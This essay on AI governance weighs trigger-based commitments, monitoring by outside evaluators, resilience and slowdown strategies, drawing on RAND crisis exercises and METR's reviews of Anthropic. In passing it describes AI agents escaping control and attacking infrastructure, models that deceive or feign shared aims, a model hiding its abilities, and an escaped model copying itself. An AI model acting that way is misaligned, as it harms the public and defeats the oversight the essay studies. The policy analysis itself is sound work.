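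In the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Bank's pandemic bonds could pay out only after 12 weeks had passed from the start of the outbreak and there was evidence that cases were still growing in poorer countries. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but the outside firm that checked the conditions did not confirm they had been met until 17 April. By then, the disease had killed well over 100,000 people. The bonds and related insurance contracts then paid about $196 million, shared among more than 60 countries. The World Bank later abandoned plans for a second issue.

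The response was reliable but the trigger was poor, and both resulted from the same bargain with investors. They wanted trigger conditions that were rare, easy to verify and hard to manipulate. Confirmed deaths in several countries fit these criteria better than early signs of an outbreak did. AI developers who have to accept a binding restriction have the same reason to bargain for a late trigger.

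### Officials in simulated AI crises

A government may also fail to act because it has no workable response. RAND has explored this in two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants play senior American officials advising the president during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario. About 50 people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts.

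In the story, they first faced a cyberattack that had taken over vehicles, robots and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and were spreading around the world.

The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If an AI had escaped control, they wanted to work closely with China to contain it. They could not do both, but they agreed on some measures that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

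Participants in all four runs wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were vulnerable, whether companies could switch them off, or what a shutdown would do to the economy. Many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be almost impossible by then. Uncertainty did not always make participants wait, because fear of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action.

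Another scenario, "Two Moonshots", comes closer to a capability trigger. An American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support, while China announces a $200 billion programme to get there within a year. Girven, who summarises 52 runs of nine scenarios for RAND, reports that participants in this scenario needed a credible way to verify technical claims and the ability to act very quickly.

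These exercises are better at revealing missing tools and information than at predicting behaviour. The cyberattack scenario begins after the harm has started, and its players had not promised any particular response. It therefore cannot show whether officials would honour an expensive commitment in response to an early warning.

### Triggers that people might have written in 2020

Some critics argue that AI has already crossed the thresholds that sensible people would have set a few years ago. They imagine an if-then commitment from 2020 that required a pause if AI appeared deceptive or misaligned, or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close. The critics conclude that companies should act as if they had signed the commitment, and pause until safety researchers at least agree on the necessary safeguards and companies have put them in place.

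If people reconsider each threshold only when a model reaches it, they can always find a reason why it does not count. Asking what they would have said beforehand reduces the influence of current profits.

A commitment that nobody made is easy to fit to the facts in hindsight. Suppose someone in 2020 could have listed 20 plausible triggers, and models have since crossed eight. A critic who now recalls only those eight will find that AI has crossed every one. Some of the eight may also have been poor warning signs. Someone in 2020 might have treated fluent conversation or success in a professional exam as a reason to pause, and dropping such a trigger after years of experience would be learning. Hindsight can also mislead people who defend dropping a trigger, since the absence of a catastrophe so far does not prove that the trigger was foolish.

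Written commitments are a fairer test. Models have fully or partly reached perhaps four of Karnofsky's six tripwires from 2024. Developers responded with some safeguards and delays, but no leading company has stopped development altogether. This supports a narrower claim than the critics make, that companies have often carried out the responses they could tolerate but have avoided a complete halt.

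The proposed pause also has no workable condition for ending. Researchers disagree about which safeguards are adequate, so waiting for them to agree could take years, and that prospect would make companies even less likely to start the pause. The retrospective question is more useful for judging a proposed change to an existing threshold. The change probably reflects learning if the new evidence about the danger would have persuaded people before any money was at stake, and time inconsistency if the main new fact is that stopping has become expensive.

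### Ways to make a commitment hold

An automatic response removes the final decision, but it also prevents officials from cancelling a false alarm. In the earlier worked example, suppose safeguards would be ready in time for 99% of dangers if officials always responded. Suppose also that officials with discretion would cancel half the false alarms but wrongly ignore one real alarm in ten. Their discretion would reduce the average loss by 0.6 if there is no danger and increase it by 18.6 if there is. The automatic rule has the lower average loss once the probability of danger exceeds about 3%.

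That figure rises to about 34% if the response is a pause that costs 100 instead of safeguards that cost 12. Automatic rules therefore suit filters and short delays much better than long pauses. A legislature could make a brief hold automatic and require a separate decision on whether to extend it.

Having an outsider judge whether the trigger has been met helps when the company that runs the test would suffer from the result. However, the outsider needs time and access to confidential evidence, and the company can no longer correct a faulty test by itself. An unclear threshold also remains unclear when an outsider judges it, as METR's reviews of the research speed-up at Anthropic showed. A judge who may only apply a formula, like the firm that checked the pandemic bonds, cannot act on an obvious danger that the formula does not cover.

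Conditions that bind all rivals address each one's fear of falling behind. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead of relying on fear of catastrophe. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, which made joining worthwhile as long as others joined. A treaty on oil pollution from tankers used technical standards that became more valuable as more countries adopted them. In the 2012 experiment with an uncertain threshold, a fine of just over €8 for withholding expensive chips would have made full cooperation each player's best choice if the others cooperated.

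Members of an AI agreement could withhold advanced chips or access to their markets from developers that refused inspection. Each member would then lose the freedom to set its own pace and would have to negotiate with all the others to change an outdated threshold. The penalty would also have to exceed what a developer expected to gain by racing ahead, which could be enormous.

Finally, a company can make its own promise harder to weaken. It could deposit money that it forfeits if it weakens a threshold without outside approval, or let a weaker version take effect only after several months' notice. In the example of the promise to stop, a deposit of more than 35 would be enough. Companies may respond by promising less, and those that do sign may avoid tests that could set off the trigger. Companies should therefore be able to strengthen a commitment without penalty, and someone else should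 decide when to test.

Even then, a penalty for changing a pledge or threshold can discourage useful revisions. In the 2026 experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, groups' initial pledges poorly predicted what they finally gave, while their pledges halfway through were generally good predictors. A rule that penalised new pledges would have discouraged the more informative ones. A similar rule would have penalised the Federal Reserve for replacing its 6.5% unemployment threshold, even though unemployment had become a misleading guide to the labour market.

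## Actions an adaptive plan requires now

Much of the work in an adaptive plan comes before any trigger fires. The Environment Agency has to keep land free for flood defences that it may not build for decades. In the invented plan against biological weapons, the government had to start work on DNA screening within two months, although it would not need the screening for more than two years.

Planners take the early steps in an adaptive plan whatever happens next, so the plan is partly a set of fixed actions. These steps set up monitoring, prepare responses and keep future options open. Like any fixed robust action, they should give acceptable results in most plausible futures, including those in which AI never becomes dangerous.

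### Five measures in three groups

The table sorts five common proposals by their main purpose. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

| Measure | Group | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Building the monitoring | Someone other than the developer can judge whether a trigger has fired |
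| Incident reporting | Building the monitoring | Officials learn of dangers that no test covers |
| Emergency procedures | Preparing the responses | Officials and companies can shut systems down without first working out how |
| Legal authority drafted in advance | Preparing the responses | An agency can restrict a model without waiting years for a law |
| Security of model weights | Keeping options open | The developer can still add filters to a model or withdraw it |

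In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team of six from METR the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some safety-relevant information because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users, so evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions instead. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

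Incident reports are more useful when independent investigators follow them up. After the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR briefly investigated how the AI agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. A law that required reports but didn't fund investigators would give officials a list of events with little information about their causes.

Emergency procedures are the least developed of the five. Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* that economic and social disruption caused by AGI could outpace every tool the government now has. They drew on 26 RAND games about such crises, played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. A government can list critical systems and rehearse a shutdown with the companies that run them, to answer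 in advance many of the questions that held up participants in RAND's cyberattack exercises.

Drafting legal authority in advance is harder to get right. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that the EU's AI Act will be difficult to amend and warns that early rules may commit institutions to a course that does not fit how AI develops. A law can reduce this problem by specifying who may act, on what finding and for how long, while letting an agency revise the technical thresholds. Even then, a later government could use the power against a company it dislikes. Orders that lapse unless a judge confirms them, as in one version of Anthropic's June framework, would limit the damage.

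Securing model weights keeps options open because nobody can undo a theft. If thieves have a 10% chance each year of stealing a model, the developer has a 73% chance of still having the only copy after three years. Cutting the annual risk to 2% raises that chance to 94%.

### Whether monitoring is safe to back in every scenario

People who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy often agree on monitoring. The argument for backing it in every scenario has five premises:

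1. Nobody knows which dangers AI will create, or when.
2. Some later decisions, such as whether to require safeguards, should depend on the answer.
3. Monitoring will produce useful evidence before those decisions are due.
4. People will decide better with the evidence than without it.
5. Monitoring costs little compared with the losses it could prevent, and it rules out no other action.

If all five hold, governments and companies should start monitoring now, whatever they expect from AI.

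The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third fails if AI progresses so fast that no response can be ready in time. It can also fail through neglect. Mengesha warns that without continuous investment, live indicators become periodic check-ins that give no early warning. In both cases, the only direct loss is the cost of monitoring.

Monitoring can do harm because legislators, voters and companies react to the fact that it exists. The fourth premise seems almost provable for a careful decision-maker acting alone, who can always ignore free information and so cannot expect to lose from it.

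Passing a monitoring law can make a legislature less likely to require safeguards now. In the worked example, the probability of danger is 20%, and the test leads to timely safeguards for 90% of dangers if officials respond. If the legislature has an even chance of requiring safeguards now and will otherwise do nothing, the expected cost is 25. Suppose it then passes a monitoring law and, feeling that it has dealt with the problem, becomes only 20% likely to require safeguards now. The expected cost rises to 35 if officials ignore every alarm and falls to about 9 if they respond to every one. The law reduces the expected cost only if officials respond to at least 38% of alarms, so a legislature should prepare the response along with the test.

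Gyges (2026) writes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke, and that presenting it as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR's work has so far prompted some outside scrutiny, though nothing close to restricting a model. After its November assessment, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the basis for its redactions.

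Another objection is that monitoring can give false assurance. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee METR's unredacted report in the letter *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off. Members of Parliament therefore have to trust METR, but METR says in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that its practices at the time would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review.

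The best reply is that evaluators have sometimes made the public less reassured. METR (2026) publicly found Anthropic's February argument about automated research inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and imprecise questions, and said the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August report described a speed-up of more than a factor of 2 as plausible, while the public version put it below 2. Without METR's access, outsiders would have had only the more reassuring public version.

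Evaluators can also publish their findings without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. These cases show that evaluators can correct an overconfident company, but not that they would catch one that set out to deceive them.

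Monitoring also requires experts, who are scarce. Someone who can tell whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities could probably help build safeguards instead. Gyges considers METR too small for its task at Anthropic, and several other developers also need evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, which should eventually increase the number of experts. But training them takes time, so more monitoring may mean less of other safety work for the next year or two. Checking whether safeguards work probably justifies the staff time of a few evaluators, but a tenth test of an ability that nobody has a plan to respond to probably does not.

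Monitoring may favour the companies that conduct or pay for the tests. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But a consultancy that helps customers adopt AI has business reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers, even if it owns no shares in them. Gyges says that METR staff have social ties to AI company employees and share a research centre with some of them, and argues that a financial auditor would have to withdraw in similar circumstances. A legislature could address the financial conflicts by charging every large developer a fee and having a public body assign the evaluators. Social ties are harder to avoid while so few people have the necessary skills.

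The fifth premise is too strong, because monitoring can crowd out other work. Monitoring is still worth adding in nearly every scenario if a response is ready and the monitoring does not displace something better, but it is a poor substitute for safeguards where the danger is likely or warning time is short.

### Resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection that does not rely on aligning every model or keeping it from people who would misuse it. Against biological weapons, that would favour measures such as DNA screening and vaccines, which still work after someone has released a dangerous model for download.

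Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit social transformation more than AI's capabilities will. If so, society has longer to adapt than the capability charts suggest. This argument is persuasive for hospitals and law firms, which have to change their procedures before AI transforms them, but less so for a small group of attackers, who have few procedures to change.

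The three researchers also want monitoring. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan regular tests on long, open-ended tasks to get early warning of it. In the first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that frontier agents had written. The researchers will repeat the tests with newer models. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, but that finding applied to well-specified tasks, so both results could be right. If they are, a trigger based on well-specified tasks would fire earlier than one based on open-ended research.

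Resilience also appeals to people who care mainly about national competition. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) uses scenarios in which AI accidents do different amounts of damage, and argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge. But resilience measures often take a long time to put in place, so their supporters cannot wait to see which dangers arrive before starting.

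### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller, who proposed the Rideout strategy at RAND, worry that countries will enter an all-out race to AGI because they believe the first to reach it will gain an overwhelming advantage. Drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they would make the American AI industry and its supporting systems more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A rival would then have less to gain from attacking, and the United States would have less reason to panic if it fell behind.

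Frelinger and Mueller say explicitly that Rideout is not a strategy for winning the race or restricting its pace, which makes the strategy easier for opponents of a slowdown to accept. But deterring a foreign government does little about a domestic model that helps a novice make a pathogen or escapes its developer's control. If progress accelerates, there is less time to respond to those dangers, even if relations between the great powers stay calm.

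The strategy would benefit from its own signposts. In RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercises, Smith and colleagues found that participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Their views on this affected how seriously they considered responses that might help American AI but destabilise a crisis. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also from RAND, puts more weight on agreement between rivals and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

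### Slowing down immediately

Supporters of an immediate slowdown argue that anyone who waits for a trigger may lose the ability to respond. Models may spread through theft or release, AI companies may become richer and more influential, and progress may speed up until governments cannot keep pace. Lifland's proposal to pause AI research at once and negotiate with China reflects this view. CFG also thinks the opportunity to shape AI is shrinking quickly, though it does not call for a pause.

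An invented example shows what has to be true for them to be right. Suppose a slowdown costs 30 and prevents harm of 200 if AI is dangerous. A government can slow AI now, or wait a year until it knows for certain whether the danger is real. If the probability of danger is p and the chance that a slowdown will still be possible next year is v, the expected cost of waiting is:

p(30v + 200(1 − v))

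If the probability of danger (p) is 20%, waiting has a lower expected loss than slowing down now when the probability that governments can still act later (v) is above about 29%. If p is 50%, v has to be above 82%. Two people who agree on the danger can therefore disagree about slowing down because only one expects governments to keep their power to act. If next year's evidence were less reliable, the case for acting now would be stronger.

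Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China, contrary to the usual objection that a country that slows down will lose to its rivals. Even if they are right about the incentives, each country still needs a way to check that the other is complying. CFG points out that satellites can identify large data centres but cannot show what developers are training inside them, and thinks meaningful cooperation may become feasible only after a serious incident. These obstacles weaken both the immediate-slowdown plan and any plan that relies on agreeing a slowdown later.

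Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. They object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A slowdown that governments use to build screening and emergency systems would partly meet this objection.

### The coordination gap

Even a well-prepared company or agency may respond badly if it does not know what the others will do. Mengesha argues that frontier safety policies focus on preventing harm and largely omit how organisations would coordinate their response if prevention failed. Each company sets its own triggers and sorts them by type of danger. Few policies would cover a cyberattack that disrupted a biology laboratory's safety systems, or a model that copied itself out of its developer's control but could not improve itself.

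In such a crisis, the people involved would have no shared vocabulary, no agreed way to escalate the problem and little knowledge of one another's plans. Mengesha attributes this to incentives. A company that slows its work or pays for standby capacity bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Companies also prefer vague plans, which give them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

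Other fields have partly solved the problem. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within set times, and nuclear regulators use a common scale to classify accidents. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would then compare the plans.

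Suppose a developer plans to wait for government instructions before shutting down an escaped model. The government plans to wait until the cloud provider confirms where the model is running, and the cloud provider plans to investigate only if the developer asks. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but if all three follow their plans, nobody acts. The authority could find this problem in an afternoon before a crisis, but during one it might delay the response by days.

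Mengesha suggests rewarding serious plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Organisations might also post bonds that they lose if they fail to act when their declared triggers are met. A minimal version would need only scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans. It could begin in one country or between two allies, provided later versions could work together.

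Mengesha expects that the registry could also fail if the scenarios are poorly chosen, companies file plans they cannot or will not carry out, or officials mistake a complete set of documents for readiness. Regular exercises would expose some of these problems.

A registry should work well for shutdowns and warnings, where most participants want to act together and mainly need to know how. For a costly pause, where each developer gains by letting the others stop, the bonds would matter much more than the published plans. Mengesha attributes the collapse of cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiments to uncertainty about how others would respond, but most players who faced an uncertain threshold gave less than they had pledged because holding back earned them more, whatever the others did.

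### Telling an option-preserving step from a mere delay

Because almost any postponement can look like a way to keep options open, supporters of a step should have to answer four questions:

1. Which later action does the step keep possible or affordable?
2. What evidence are they waiting for, and what result would change the decision?
3. Will that evidence arrive at least one lead time before the harm?
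4. What will happen on the review date if the evidence is still unclear?

If a step keeps no options open and there is no answer to the other three questions about it, it is only a delay. Some useful steps, such as protecting model weights, can be taken without further evidence because they keep several responses available.

| Step | What it keeps possible | What happens next | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
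| Keeping land free beside the Thames | Building later defences | Officials review the indicators every five years | Preserves an option, if they decide early enough |
| Protecting model weights | Filters, user checks and withdrawal | The protection continues | Preserves several options |
| Evaluators with no prepared response | Nothing by themselves | They publish reports | Delay, if they replace safeguards |
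| Postponing the EU's high-risk AI rules | More time to finish technical standards | The rules start on fixed dates, whether or not the standards are ready | Mostly delay |
| Postponing a biological-weapons law for "further study" | Nothing | Nobody has set a date or a decisive result | Mere delay |

In the slowdown example, with a 20% probability of danger and a 50% chance that a slowdown will still be possible next year, waiting has an expected loss of 23. If better weight security raises that chance to 80%, the expected loss falls to about 13, so the security is worth up to 10 even if it has no other benefit. If the government does nothing and the chance falls to 25%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 31.5, which is more than the loss of 30 from slowing down immediately.
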